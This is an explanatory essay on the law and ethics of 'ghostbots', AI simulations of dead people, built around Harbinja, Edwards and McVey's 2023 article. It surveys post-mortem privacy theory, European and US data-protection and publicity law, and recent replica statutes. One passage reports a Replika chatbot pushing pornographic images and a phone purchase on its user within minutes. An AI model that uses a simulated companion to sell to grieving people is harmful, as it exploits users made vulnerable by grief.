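# "Governing Ghostbots": Harbinja, Edwards and McVey on AI Simulations of the Dead

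## Ghostbots and the idea of privacy after death

A ghostbot is a digital recreation of a dead person's appearance, voice or personality, usually made with artificial intelligence (AI). *Governing ghostbots*, by the legal scholars Edina Harbinja, Lilian Edwards and Marisa McVey, uses the word to cover what other writers call post-mortem avatars, replicas, holographs, chatbots or deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that falsely appear authentic). The article went online in February 2023 and appears in volume 48 of *Computer Law & Security Review* as article 105791. At the time of publication, Harbinja was at Aston University, Edwards at Newcastle University and McVey at Queen's University Belfast. *Governing ghostbots* examines who, if anyone, may control a simulation of a dead person. It proposes that people should be able to settle the matter while alive, through a binding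 "do not bot me" clause in a will or in a platform's account settings.

The article came out of an online workshop funded by the *Modern Law Review* and held on 19 April 2021. Researchers from Aston, Newcastle and Southampton universities organised it and invited psychologists, philosophers, sociologists and practising lawyers as well as legal academics. The Society for Computers and Law (SCL) published the resulting position paper, *Emerging Technologies, Personality Laws and the Dead* (2021), which McVey prepared with Holly Hancock of Southampton.

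For reasons of space, the 2023 article deals only briefly with copyright, fraud, consumer protection, tort (the law of civil wrongs), product liability and pornography law. The limited treatment of copyright is a weakness, because heirs inherit the copyright in a dead person's letters, and that may give them more control over the material used to make a ghostbot than any privacy rule does.

### From moving photographs to synthetic speech

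Ghostbots vary considerably in sophistication. Deep Nostalgia, which the genealogy website MyHeritage launched in February 2021, is a simple one. A user uploads a still photograph of a dead relative, and the software applies a fixed sequence of movements to make the face blink, nod or smile. It handles only single headshots. MyHeritage deliberately left out speech, possibly to avoid complaints about privacy and abuse. The company reported 78 million animations.

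HereAfter AI adds limited conversation. While alive, a user records stories and answers to common questions, and can upload photographs to go with them. After the user's death, chosen family members can ask the app questions, and it replays the matching story in the dead person's voice. The app seems to rely on hand-written rules, with little or no machine learning, and Harbinja and colleagues do not count the result as a "full-blown" ghostbot.

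The most advanced example in "Governing Ghostbots" is a fake episode of the podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience* from October 2022. An AI-generated voice of Steve Jobs, the Apple co-founder who died in 2011, talks with Rogan for 19 minutes and sounds quite natural.

The sophistication of a simulation does not indicate whether the person consented to it. Users of HereAfter AI make their own recordings, knowing what they are for. The people in old photographs did not agree to be simulated, and neither did Jobs. Consent was also at issue in a documentary about the television chef Anthony Bourdain, which used an artificial version of his voice to speak words he never recorded. The director and Bourdain's widow, who was also his literary executor, disagreed about whether anyone had given permission.

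Startups now use a dead person's emails, photographs and voice recordings to build AI simulations that family and friends can interact with, according to CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* (2026). Marketplace's *Talking with AI ghosts of loved ones* (2026) reported in October that the market for these simulations is growing.

Some of the harms are easy to foresee. Relatives may come to depend on a ghostbot and never get past their grief, though Harbinja and colleagues regard this as an open question. A bot may pick up racist language and repeat it in a grandparent's voice. Companies may use ghostbots to sell things to the bereaved. One of the three authors set up a chatbot on Replika, an app marketed partly for creating chatbots of the dead. Within minutes, the author received offers to buy pornographic pictures of the avatar and, after the bot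 asked about the author's phone, a Samsung handset.

Harbinja, Edwards and McVey expect existing law on hate speech, fraud and consumer protection to cover much of this. The dead person's own interest is harder to fit into existing law, so they draw on the idea of privacy after death, which Edwards and Harbinja had been developing for a decade.

### Post-mortem privacy and the Ellsworth emails

Edwards and Harbinja (2013), in *Protecting Post-Mortem Privacy*, defined post-mortem privacy as a person's right "to preserve and control what becomes of" their reputation, dignity, integrity, secrets or memory after death. Neither succession law nor the privacy literature had an established category for it. Much of their argument depends on a 2005 Michigan probate case, *In re Ellsworth*.

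When Justin Ellsworth, a US marine, died in action, his family asked Yahoo for the log-in details to his email account. Yahoo refused because its terms of service made accounts non-transferable and ended all rights to their contents at death. The terms also allowed Yahoo to delete everything once it received a death certificate. The family argued that as heirs they were entitled to his "last words", and they wanted the messages he had exchanged with other people as well as those he had sent to them. The judge let Yahoo keep the password but ordered it to give the family a CD with copies of the emails.

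Most commentators thought the family was plainly in the right. Edwards and Harbinja were less sure. They imagined that the marine had been having a secret affair with a fellow soldier, and that some of the emails said outright that his widow must never know. Handing over the CD would then reveal the affair to the person he had hidden it from. Nothing suggests that this was true of Ellsworth, but the court's solution would have been the same if it had been, because the court treated the emails as something to inherit and nobody in the proceedings was responsible for asking what the dead man would have wanted.

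A later case had the opposite outcome. Sahar Daftary fell to her death from a Manchester apartment building in 2008. Her family disputed that it was suicide and sought her Facebook records through the Californian courts. In 2012 the court refused to compel Facebook to produce them, relying on a federal statute that protects stored communications. It did not decide whether Facebook could release them voluntarily. Edwards and Harbinja think Daftary's privacy was protected largely as a by-product of rules that Congress wrote for the living.

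One might object that there is nothing new here, since people have always inherited diaries and letters. Edwards and Harbinja answer with several differences between paper and digital traces:

- **Volume.** Once only public figures left papers that interested strangers, whereas now almost everybody leaves an intimate record. The authors cite a 2011 survey by the security company McAfee in which the average respondent had 2,777 digital files. That is a vendor's figure, but the direction of change is hardly in doubt.
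- **Durability.** A person could burn letters, or tell an executor to do it. Copies of an email sit on several servers and other people's machines, and nobody can be certain of deleting them all.
- **Shared authorship.** A Facebook profile contains friends' comments, photographs and tributes alongside its owner's posts. The psychologist Elaine Kasket, whom they quote, asks whether it represents one person or a collection of relationships.
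- **Platform control.** The company that hosts the material decides in practice who can see, keep or erase it, under a contract that few users read.

Each of these matters for ghostbots, which the 2013 article hardly discusses. A developer needs a large, lasting and copyable archive of someone's messages to imitate them.

### What survives death in law

Edwards and Harbinja then compared how legal systems treat the dead. They found that in common law countries such as England and the United States, heirs inherit property, but legal protection of personality, including reputation and dignity, mostly ends at death. The old maxim for this is *actio personalis moritur cum persona*, or "a personal action dies with the person". An English court applied the rule in 2013, when it declined to give a ruling because a libel claimant had died while waiting for judgment.

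The American right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their name, voice or likeness. In some states heirs can enforce it long after the person's death, for 40 years in Florida and 100 in Indiana. Edwards and Harbinja think this apparent exception still fits the rule, because American law has come to treat publicity as property and mostly protects the income of celebrities.

Civil law systems, the codified systems of continental Europe, offer more support for privacy after death. They recognise personality rights, which protect a person's name, image, honour and dignity, and some of these rights continue after death. Germany offers the strongest protection. Its Constitutional Court held in the *Mephisto* case that the state's duty to defend human dignity does not end with death. French law is more mixed. France's highest civil court has held that the right to sue over privacy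 ends when its holder dies, but an author's moral rights, such as the right to object to the mutilation of a work, last for ever.

The difference may not help a German user much. The largest platforms are American and apply their own contracts worldwide, so the family of a German marine with a Yahoo account would have met the same refusal, at least at first.

At the end of the article, Edwards and Harbinja distinguished "negative" post-mortem privacy, the right to keep matters secret after death, from "positive" post-mortem privacy, the right to control one's image or brand. They judged the positive kind much more likely to win legal protection, because common-law lawyers can treat an image as property and civil-law lawyers can treat it as a matter of dignity. They found little support for protecting secrets in either tradition.

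A ghostbot can misuse a dead person's image by copying their face or voice. If its makers trained it on the person's private messages, it may also disclose what those messages contain. A law that covers only likeness would not address those disclosures.

### Autonomy, wills and avatars

The 2013 article was clearer about the gap in the law than about why it should be filled. *Post-mortem privacy 2.0* (Harbinja, 2017) justifies filling it on the basis of autonomy. Harbinja starts from the liberal idea, drawn from John Stuart Mill, Joseph Raz and others, that people should be at least part authors of their own lives. Privacy is part of this because control over information about themselves helps people make choices and carry them out. The law already extends autonomy past death in one area, by letting people make wills. Since much of what people leave behind online is personal data, Harbinja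 concludes that they should be able to decide what happens to it, as they can with property, and that their wishes should in principle come before those of their family or the platform.

Harbinja answers two objections. The first is that legal personality ends at death, so nobody is left to hold a right. She replies that the law is not so consistent, since a will lets a dead person control what happens to their wealth, and moral rights can outlive an author. The second is that the dead cannot suffer harm. She replies that, by the same reasoning, people should not care how their estates are distributed, since they will not be present to mind, yet most legal systems respect wills.

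The analogy with wills shows that the law can follow the wishes of the dead, but it gives weaker support for enforcing someone's wish not to be made into a ghostbot. Wills mostly transfer property to living people, who benefit and have a reason to enforce them, whereas a ban on a ghostbot may benefit no one alive. Edwards and Harbinja pointed out in 2013 that courts often ignore or strike down personal wishes in wills, such as a preference for burial over cremation. Harbinja accepts that the interests of others, including free speech, must limit the right, and leaves the balancing to later work.

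*'Be Right Back'* (Edwards, Schafer and Harbinja, 2020), a book chapter, brought avatars of the dead into the argument. Its subtitle asks what rights people have over post-mortem avatars of themselves. The chapter opens with the *Black Mirror* episode from which it takes its name, in which a young widow, Martha, signs up to a service that imitates her dead partner, Ash. At first the service writes emails in his style, working from his social media posts and messages. Later it adds his voice, using private videos and photographs, and finally a body. The service asks for Martha's consent before it uses the private material, but the chapter's question is about Ash's rights. That question extends the discussion from access to a dead person's emails to the use of those emails to build an avatar.

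### Whether anyone can wrong the dead

The idea of privacy after death assumes that a dead person can be wronged. Huw Beverley-Smith, an English authority on image rights, states the traditional view that "reputation and injured dignity are generally of no concern to a deceased person." Harm seems to require someone who suffers it, and a dead person no longer exists. If the victim is instead the person who was once alive, then the harm appears to run backwards in time, because a ghostbot built this year would have to harm someone who died years ago.

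George Pitcher, one of two philosophers Harbinja and colleagues rely on, argued in 1984 that the victim of a posthumous harm is the "antemortem" person, the one who once lived. On his account, the later event makes it true that a misfortune lay ahead of that person, without altering the earlier life. If a woman guards her letters for decades and her nephew publishes them after her funeral, Pitcher would say that she was already unlucky while she lived, although neither she nor anybody else could have known it.

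Joel Feinberg dated the harm more exactly, arguing that it begins when the person has invested so much in a future outcome that it becomes one of their interests. From then on, the interest is "doomed" because later events will defeat it.

Feinberg's version applies more clearly to some people than to others. If someone dreaded a digital double and said so, a ghostbot would defeat a clear interest of theirs. Someone who died in 1990 without ever imagining a chatbot had, at most, a general interest in dignity or privacy, and it is harder to show that a ghostbot injures that interest. The account therefore most strongly supports a rule that enforces wishes people actually expressed.

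Tina Davey, a legal scholar, adds a harm that occurs during life. People who know that their secrets may come out after they die may avoid writing frank messages or keeping a diary, which lawyers call a chilling effect. This argument avoids most of the metaphysical questions because the person harmed is still alive. But it depends on a factual claim about how people behave, and Harbinja and colleagues cite no measurement of it.

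The philosopher Patrick Stokes, who took part in the 2021 workshop, argues that a person's digital remains allow them to persist after biological death as an "ethical patient", a being to whom others can owe duties, and that these remains deserve the kind of moral regard people give to corpses. Harbinja and colleagues find this convincing. But Stokes concludes that there is a duty *not* to delete the remains, which is hard to reconcile with their own project, because a person who wanted to rule out a ghostbot might well ask for all their messages to be deleted.

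Nwabueze and White (2026), in *Privacy law and the dead*, argue that the dead can suffer "unfelt harm". A living person can be harmed by something they never experience, such as the frustration of a desire they never learn about, and Nwabueze and White see no reason to treat the dead differently. This answers the objection that harm must be felt. It is a weaker answer to the objection that harm requires an existing victim, because the living person in the comparison still exists when their desire is frustrated. Answering that objection still seems to require an account like Pitcher's.

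One can accept that the dead can be harmed without accepting a new legal right. The workshop's position paper describes the arguments for posthumous harm as seemingly convincing, but treats it as "another matter" whether law should be based on a feeling that some act intrudes on the dead.

### How far American law already protects the dead

Jennifer Rothman and Anita Allen, of the University of Pennsylvania, examine existing law in *Postmortem Privacy* (2024), an article in the *Michigan Law Review*. They trace the rule that the dead have no privacy rights to an 1895 New York decision and show that American courts and legislatures have departed from it almost ever since.

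Claims over photographs of the dead are the clearest example. Vanessa Bryant recovered about $30 million after crash-scene pictures of her husband, the basketball player Kobe Bryant, and their daughter were taken and shared without authorisation. As early as 1912, Kentucky's highest court sided with the parents of dead conjoined twins against a photographer who had made extra pictures of the infants and tried to register one for copyright. But some claims have failed. In 1951 a Massachusetts court dismissed parents' claims over a newspaper photograph of their daughter's body.

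Publicity rights have grown faster. Rothman and Allen date the change to the summer of 1977, when the Supreme Court compared the right of publicity to copyrights and patents, and Elvis Presley's death led to a fight over the profits from his identity. Many states have since extended the right beyond death, for anywhere from ten years to forever. Relatives also have long-standing rights over burial and the treatment of a body. Only "false light" claims, which concern misleading portrayals, still largely end at death, though people might want to bring them over a ghostbot that attributes invented statements to a dead person.

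In most of the photograph cases, the courts recognize an injury to the survivors rather than to the dead. This offers some protection when a stranger makes a ghostbot of someone's father, but little when the family makes it, because the people with the right to complain are the ones who wanted it.

Rothman and Allen think the living provide a better reason for a postmortem right than the dead do. They point to people who care now about their treatment after death, whom they call "future-decedents", to bereaved relatives, and to society's interest in treating the dead with respect. They want the law to protect everyone, famous or not, and to let both future-decedents and survivors limit commercial use of the dead. They think current law has the wrong priorities because it mainly rewards commercial value and encourages unrelated companies to profit from dead celebrities. According to Sergio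 Pareja's review of their article, they would limit the right's duration, scope and transferability, among other things, and make exceptions for public mourning and commemoration.

Their future-decedent resembles the person Harbinja and colleagues have in mind, someone alive today who would rather not become a ghostbot. If the right is based on that person's present interests, one can defend a "do not bot me" clause without first proving that the dead can be harmed.

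## Who controls a dead person's data under existing law

Harbinja and colleagues expect public order and equality laws to apply to abusive ghostbots, as well as hate speech, fraud and consumer laws. If a bot spreads lies about a living person, that person can sue for defamation.

The law on sexual ghostbots is less settled. Harbinja, Edwards and McVey report that around 90% or more of deepfakes are sexual and made without permission, and they expect UK pornography law to apply to sexual deepfakes of the dead. They consider whether a sexual ghostbot could count as "extreme pornography" involving a corpse, which is a crime merely to possess, but doubt that an English court would agree. They note in a footnote that the English offence of sharing intimate images without consent, as it stood in 2023, could not apply, because in English law the dead can neither give nor withhold consent.

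Harbinja and colleagues compare mourners who receive sales pitches like the Replika bot's to children who see junk food advertised in cartoons, because grief makes people easier to deceive or pressure. Consumer law may be hard to enforce here. The UK's competition regulator, for example, has been trying since 2018 to make online influencers disclose paid endorsements.

### Evidence on emotional dependence

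Harbinja and colleagues doubt that emotional dependence on a ghostbot would count as a legal issue. Two studies from 2026 offer some early evidence on the risk.

For *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026), Manning, Sullivan and colleagues recruited 16 bereaved people aged 22 to 50. Each described a dead relative or friend and then spent about 20 minutes chatting with each of two simulations. One spoke as the dead person, and the other described them in the third person. A researcher passed the messages to GPT-4 and lightly edited the replies, which took 60 to 90 seconds to arrive.

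Most participants liked the experience, and one said it gave her "the closure I needed so bad". Several worried about people relying on the first-person version, though mostly people other than themselves. One woman feared that her brother could become addicted to looking for answers about a death he still could not understand. Participants also tended to call the third-person version "grandma" or "grandpa", so this more cautious design did not reliably keep them at a distance. A single supervised session cannot show whether anyone would become dependent.

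Li and Lan (2026), in *Remember You*, interviewed 26 people in China who had used a simulation of a dead person for one month to two years. One called hers a "crutch". Many knew they might rely on it too much, and they often stepped back when the bot got a memory wrong. Some users' real memories began to blur with new ones the bot had helped create. This is better evidence about long-term use, but Li and Lan had no comparison group, and they recruited on social media platforms where people discuss digital mourning, so they may have missed people who had a bad experience and left.

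Ghostbots are probably riskier for some bereaved people than for others. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*, an interview study, cites research finding that about 9.8% of people develop prolonged grief disorder after a natural death, compared with 49% after an unnatural or traumatic one. A ghostbot could be harmless for most users but dangerous for people bereaved by suicide or violence, and studies of 16 or 26 people are too small to show whether this is the case.

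The Chinese interviews also show that users control ghostbots in practice, since they chose what to enter and corrected the bot when it sounded wrong. One grandmother's privacy depended entirely on her granddaughter, who kept the grandmother's private affairs out of the bot, citing an old saying about not spreading family shame.

### Control or property

The messages, photographs and recordings used to build a ghostbot contain personal data, which European law defines as information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives living people rights over their personal data, including to see it, correct it and sometimes have it erased. Harbinja and colleagues describe two ways the law could treat this data after the person dies.

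Under a "control" model, people's rights over their data would continue in some form after death, so a person could veto a ghostbot in advance. Somebody would still have to enforce the veto, and that might be the heir who wants the bot.

Under a "property" model, heirs would inherit a dead person's data much as they inherit a car or the copyright in letters. Only they could make or license a ghostbot, even if the person's messages were on other people's phones or a company's servers. They could also stop friends, distant relatives or fans from making rival versions.

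If a widow wants a ghostbot that her husband had refused, she can have one made under the property model but not under the control model.

Current law does not fully adopt either model. Harbinja and colleagues take it as largely settled that nobody owns personal data, and report that European privacy scholars overwhelmingly oppose changing this. They do not explain why, but the usual reasons are that the EU treats data protection as a fundamental right, and that people who sold their data as property could lose the power to object to its use. Large companies would also generally write the sales contracts. Much data relates to several people at once, so it is unclear who would own a group chat, for example. This is an especially serious problem for ghostbots, which often need conversations as raw material.

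Harbinja, Edwards and McVey were wary of a 2022 proposal by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, to create a third category of property for assets such as cryptocurrency. They called it "rather opportunistic" and thought it could lead to ownership of personal data. Parliament has since passed the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, which confirms that a digital thing can be property without fitting either of the two traditional categories. The Act leaves the courts to decide which things qualify and does not mention personal data.

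### One ghostbot in Italy, Estonia and the UK

Harbinja and colleagues test the law with an example. A man dies, and a friend who is not his heir scrapes the dead man's public Facebook posts, along with other people's comments. The friend builds a chatbot that tells stories in the man's style, including one that his widow was unfaithful.

The widow is alive, so she has some claims of her own, though the article mostly doesn't discuss them. In any EU country she can rely on the GDPR for data about herself. In England she could sue for defamation if the story is false, or perhaps for misuse of private information if it is true. A remedy is harder to find for the use of her husband's words and manner, or for a story that damages only him.

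The GDPR does not cover dead people's data, but Recital 27, in the preamble, allows member states to make their own rules for it. A growing number have done so, and their rules differ widely.

**Italy** is one of them, as its data protection authority, the Garante per la privacy (2023), noted in a decision on access to a dead person's data. The national privacy code, in the Garante's 2026 consolidated text, lets people exercise a dead person's rights under articles 15 to 22 of the GDPR if they have an interest of their own, are acting as the dead person's agent, or have family reasons that deserve protection. "Governing Ghostbots" mentions heirs, but the code does not require the claimant to be one.

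The widow would probably qualify. She could use article 17 of the GDPR, the right to erasure or "right to be forgotten", to ask for the whole bot to be deleted or for certain data to be removed from it. She might still lose, because article 17 has an exception for freedom of expression. The GDPR also does not apply to purely personal or household activities, so it might not cover a bot that the friend kept at home and showed to nobody.

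**Estonia** generally requires anyone who wants to process a dead person's data to get the heirs' consent, under the *Personal Data Protection Act* (2019) as it stood when the article appeared. The requirement lasts for 10 years after the death, or 20 if the person died as a minor. Harbinja and colleagues suggest that heirs could withdraw consent and demand that the friend stop using the data.

The text of the Act makes this less certain. The friend does not need the successors' consent if there is another legal basis for using the data, and the University of Tartu gives researchers the same guidance. The friend might argue that the bot is a work of art, since the Act allows artistic and literary uses without consent if they do not cause excessive damage to the person's rights. If there are several successors, consent from any one of them is enough, so the widow could not block the bot simply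 by refusing consent if the couple's son approved of it.

**The UK** gives the dead man's relatives the least protection. Its data protection law covers only living people, and his personal representatives cannot sue for defamation or misuse of private information on his behalf. Harbinja and colleagues conclude that relatives and friends would have no remedy under these laws even if the bot told damaging lies. That is right for an invented story that the husband stole from his employer, but too sweeping for the story about the widow, because her own reputation is at stake.

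### Relatives' own right to private life

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life and binds the UK as well as EU countries. The right ends at death, and relatives do not inherit it. But an attack on a dead person can sometimes violate a living relative's own rights.

Harbinja and colleagues rely on the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of M.L. v. Slovakia* (2021). They describe it as a parent's successful claim over "tawdry" photographs of a son, published several years after his death. They say the son was a priest who had killed himself after a criminal conviction. According to the judgment, however, the articles appeared two years after he died, the court used "tawdry" for the allegations in them, and his mother denied that he had killed himself.

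The priest was convicted of sexual offences in 1999 and 2002, and both convictions were legally spent by the time he died in 2006. In 2008 three Slovak tabloids published articles with his full name and intimate details of his life, one of them with pictures. They claimed the Church had offered a guarantee to keep him out of prison and that he had confessed before his suicide. The journalists later struggled to name their sources, and the bishop's office denied that the newspapers had contacted it.

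His mother sued to defend her son's memory, as Slovak law allows close relatives to do, and for the harm to herself. In 2012 a district court ordered the publishers to apologise for untrue claims about him, but refused her damages. It found no proof that the articles had affected her dignity, partly because she had not lived with her son. It also held that any right to damages would have been personal to him and could not pass to her. A higher court overturned the order to apologise, and by 2015 she had lost the entire case.

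The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation and awarded the mother €5,000 for non-financial harm. It accepted that sexual abuse by clergy was a matter of public interest, but thought the newspapers could have informed the public from the criminal files alone. The Slovak courts had failed to weigh her private life properly against the publishers' freedom of expression. Her private life and identity were affected because her son's reputation was "part and parcel" of them.

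In the final balancing, the judges weigh the mother's rights, but some of their reasoning sounds as though the son still had rights too. They refer to his "legitimate interests" and write that his past conduct could not deprive him entirely of article 8's protection.

The widow in the ghostbot example has one advantage over M.L. because the bot makes claims about her directly, while the tabloids did not mention M.L. But a friend's chatbot may reach far fewer people than a front page, and article 8 applies only if the effect on her is serious enough. The remedy would also be slow. Claims in Strasbourg are against states, so the widow would first have to sue the friend in her own country, and M.L. waited 13 years from her first lawsuit to her final judgment.

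*ECtHR judgment may have significant consequences for domestic libel and privacy law*, a commentary from the London barristers' chambers 5RB, suggests that the case may also let relatives in the UK use their own article 8 rights to bring claims based on a dead person's reputation. If English courts accepted this, English law would offer somewhat more protection than Harbinja and colleagues describe.

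### Inferred facts and rival bots

Ghostbots raise problems that a newspaper article does not, because machine learning can derive facts that nobody wrote down. In the paper's examples, software can detect that a dead man kept visiting the same place, because it appears in the background of his photographs, or that he often mentioned an ex-partner in his WhatsApp messages. Harbinja and colleagues ask whether heirs could have this "new personal data" erased as well. The GDPR's definition of personal data is broad enough to include inferences about an identifiable person, so a national law that extends the right of erasure to the dead may cover them. But these inferences would be hard to erase in practice, because deleting a photograph does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

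The material may also concern living people. The scraped comments belong partly to the friends who wrote them, and some of those friends may want the bot to stay. Others may object, and because they are alive they have their own GDPR rights, which could make them better placed than the dead man's family to challenge the bot. The public may also have an interest in keeping some of the material available, for example if it reveals proven crimes.

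Harbinja, Edwards and McVey then imagine two ghostbots of the same man, one made by a relative and one by a friend. They ask whether the relative could use article 8 to keep the family's version online and have the friend's taken down. It is unclear who would decide which was more faithful to him, or whether that would matter, since article 8 protects the living claimant.

The recent studies give some reason to doubt that the family's version would be more accurate. Manning and colleagues found that people judged a simulation more by whether it felt right than by whether its facts were correct, and Li and Lan found that users came to idealise the dead person. A relative might therefore sincerely prefer the less accurate version.

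### Remedies for heirs and the wishes of the dead

Suppose instead that the friend's bot is flattering and the widow loves it, but her husband had told everyone he never wanted to become a chatbot. In Italy she can choose not to ask for erasure, and in Estonia she can consent. She has no injury to claim under article 8, and in the UK nobody could sue on his behalf under data protection or defamation law. Harbinja, Edwards and McVey's main objection to the existing remedies is that they let heirs decide whether to act and give the dead person little control.

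The same rules can help relatives obtain the material for a ghostbot. In a case before the Tribunale di Bologna, a mother sought access to photographs and videos on her dead son's device, hoping to ease the emptiness and pain his death had caused. She relied on "family reasons" under the Italian code. Nothing suggests that she wanted a ghostbot, but a parent who did would need much the same files.

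A UK bill introduced in the House of Commons in January 2022 would have strengthened relatives' rights further by letting next of kin access a dead person's devices. Harbinja and colleagues call it "highly flawed" because it took no account of the dead person's privacy. They mention a different standard, from the scholars Michael Birnhack and Tal Morse, under which the law would protect living people's reasonable expectations about their treatment after death, balanced against other people's interests.

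The EU's current plans to amend the GDPR do not appear to address dead people's data. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's guide to the proposals, lists changes on AI, data breaches, automated decisions and the definition of personal data, but none on data of the dead. France's comments to the Council of the EU (2026), where member states negotiate the text, welcomed a revision that would keep the existing definition instead of the proposed one.

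Germany protects dignity after death, and France protects a person's image more broadly than the UK does. A 2016 French law also lets people leave instructions for how their data should be handled after they die. Article 49 of China's Personal Information Protection Law allows close relatives to access, correct and delete a dead person's data unless that person arranged otherwise.

Italy's code offers a similar choice. People can tell an online service in writing that nobody may exercise some or all of their data rights after they die, which complicates the claim in "Governing Ghostbots" that these laws only give rights to heirs. The statement must be specific, free and informed, and it cannot harm other people's financial rights arising from the death or their ability to defend themselves in court. The person who made it can withdraw it at any time. Someone who feared becoming a ghostbot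 could forbid relatives to access their messages, but leave the right of erasure in place and appoint an agent to use it.

But this would be a clumsy way to prevent a ghostbot. The ban stops other people from using the dead person's data rights, but it does not forbid anyone from building a bot. If it also covered erasure, it would take away the widow's best remedy. It must also be sent to the company that holds the data, so a notice sent to Facebook would not affect a friend who had already copied the posts.

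## New York's replica law and the EU AI Act

Harbinja and colleagues doubted that legislatures would soon prioritize a dedicated ghostbot law, so they examined two laws that deal with parts of the problem. One is a New York statute on the publicity rights of dead celebrities. The other is the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft when their article appeared. Both have changed since.

### The New York statute of 2020

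Governor Andrew Cuomo signed the New York law in late 2020, and it took effect in May 2021. Until then, the state's right of publicity had protected only living people. The new section 50-f of the Civil Rights Law created separate rights for "deceased personalities" and "deceased performers". Both rights cover only people who were domiciled in New York when they died. According to the Copyright Clearance Center's *New York Enacts New Post Mortem Right of Publicity*, the law applies only to deaths on or after 29 May 2021.

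A deceased personality is someone whose name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness had commercial value when they died, or gained it because they died, whether or not they made money from it during their life. For forty years after the death, anyone using that person's identity in a product or an advertisement needs permission from whoever holds the right. The holders, usually heirs, must register a claim with the New York Secretary of State and cannot sue over anything that happened before they registered.

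The law defined a deceased performer as someone who had regularly acted, sung, danced or played an instrument for a living. It protected these performers against digital replicas, which it defined as new computer-generated performances that they never gave, but realistic enough to convince a reasonable observer that they had. LexBlog, a legal blog network, noted that heirs did not have to register to enforce this right.

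To protect free speech, the law made exceptions for satire, news, commentary and many literary and artistic works. It prohibited a replica only if the public was likely to think the rights holder had authorised it. A producer could therefore avoid liability by stating conspicuously in the credits that the replica was unauthorised.

Harbinja and colleagues conclude that New York "paves the way" in protecting celebrities against ghostbots, but they leave out two limits that excluded most ghostbots from the replica rule. The rule covered only live musical performances and scripted audiovisual works in which the replica played a fictional character, whereas a chatbot improvises and usually plays the dead person. The law also exempted portrayals of performers as themselves, however fictionalised, except in live music. A hologram of a dead singer giving a concert needed consent or a disclaimer,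 but a simulation of her chatting to fans at home probably needed neither. A company selling the simulation might still have violated the separate rule on products by using her name and voice.

### Whether the law protects dignity

"Governing Ghostbots" accepts in its abstract that New York may have acted mainly to protect economic interests, but argues that the law also shows a concern for dignity and privacy. The article's main evidence is the legislature's supporting memorandum, which says that celebrities and their successors should not be forced to commercialise the right.

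Some lawmakers did talk about more than money. In the signing announcement, reposted in HamletHub's *Legislation (S5959D /A.5605-C) Establishes Right to Publicity Protections for Deceased Individuals*, State Senator Diane Savino welcomed protection against people who superimpose artists' images onto pornography to damage the artists' reputations. But the pornography rule is in a different section of the law. Harbinja and colleagues describe it in one footnote as a right for the living, but write in another that New York now protects the dead against revenge porn.

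The wording of section 50-f fits an economic purpose better. It describes the rights as freely transferable "property rights", so an investment company could buy a dead actor's likeness and license it to anyone. If the likeness had no commercial value, there is no right, however degrading the use. The power to refuse is weak evidence against this reading, because a landowner can also refuse to sell.

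The disclaimer is the strongest evidence against the claim in "Governing Ghostbots". A notice in the credits can stop audiences from thinking that an actress's estate approved a film, but it does not remove the indignity of making her perform scenes she would have turned down. Cohen (2023), in *Digital Purgatory and the Rights of the Dead*, argues that existing state laws do not adequately protect people from dignitary and emotional harms, and proposes a federal statute to return the right of publicity to its original purpose of privacy and control.

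Some heirs will no doubt use a property right to defend a dead person's memory, but whether that person's dignity is protected depends on who owns the right and what they want from it.

### What New York changed in 2025

New York has since removed the disclaimer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on 11 December 2025 that took effect immediately, according to Mondaq's *New York legislation requires disclosure on AI generated performers in advertising*. The article describes the law as requiring consent from heirs or executors.

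New York law already required consent, but under the old text, using a replica without it was unlawful only if the use was also likely to deceive the public. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025) deleted both the deception test and the disclaimer provision, so a lack of consent is now enough, even with a disclaimer in the credits. The law firm MSK says that a plaintiff need only show that the replica was unauthorised, although the text also requires the user to have known this.

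The amendment extends the replica rule to any audiovisual work or sound recording. Under the amendment, services that display or sell replicas can also lose their immunity if they don't remove a work as soon as is feasible after the rights holder notifies them.

But the law has become narrower in one respect, because a deceased performer must now also be a "deceased personality", someone whose identity had commercial value. The old wording covered a little-known session musician who played for a living. Now the musician's heirs may first have to prove that somebody would have paid to use the musician's name or likeness.

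The amended law's coverage of ghostbots is also uncertain. It does not cover text-only bots, because a digital replica must reproduce someone's voice or appearance. The exception for performers portrayed as themselves remains, but it now allows "some degree" of fictionalisation where it used to allow any degree. A court would have to decide whether a bot that invents hours of new conversation exceeds that limit.

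The amendment supports Harbinja and colleagues' view better than the version of the law they had, since using a replica without permission is now wrong even when it fools nobody. But the permission still comes from the rights holder. Under the current text in Public.law's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 50-F*, a person can pass on the right by will, contract, gift or trust, and could choose someone who would refuse every request. If an actor only writes that he never wants a replica and leaves everything to his daughter, section 50-f does not make his wish binding on her.

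### California, Congress and Denmark

When Harbinja and colleagues wrote, they knew of no other state that had extended publicity rights to digital replicas of the dead. California did so in September 2024. Under the California Legislature's *AB-1836 Use of likeness* (2024), anyone who makes or distributes a replica of a deceased personality in an expressive audiovisual work or sound recording without consent owes at least $10,000. The protection lasts 70 years and is not limited to performers. It does not require the person to have lived in California, but it still depends on commercial value. The bill's declared aim is to protect "all intellectual property" from exploitation, and it does not mention dignity.

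Steve Jobs's heirs could not use New York's law against the fake podcast with him, because he died in 2011 and lived in California. California's law covers people who died before it passed, so a similar podcast made there today would probably need his heirs' consent unless it counted as satire, parody or commentary. California also exempts documentary, historical and biographical portrayals of people as themselves, unless the maker intends to pass the work off as an authentic recording and succeeds.

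As in New York, consent must come from whoever received the right by contract or will, or otherwise from the closest relatives. If the relatives disagree, those with more than half of the interest decide. A dead person's own wishes count only if they chose who would hold the right in a will or contract.

A federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, would cover more people by protecting all Americans, including those who are not famous (Ripon Advance, *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act*, 2026). It would create an intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness and require platforms to remove unlicensed deepfakes (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the bill on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026).

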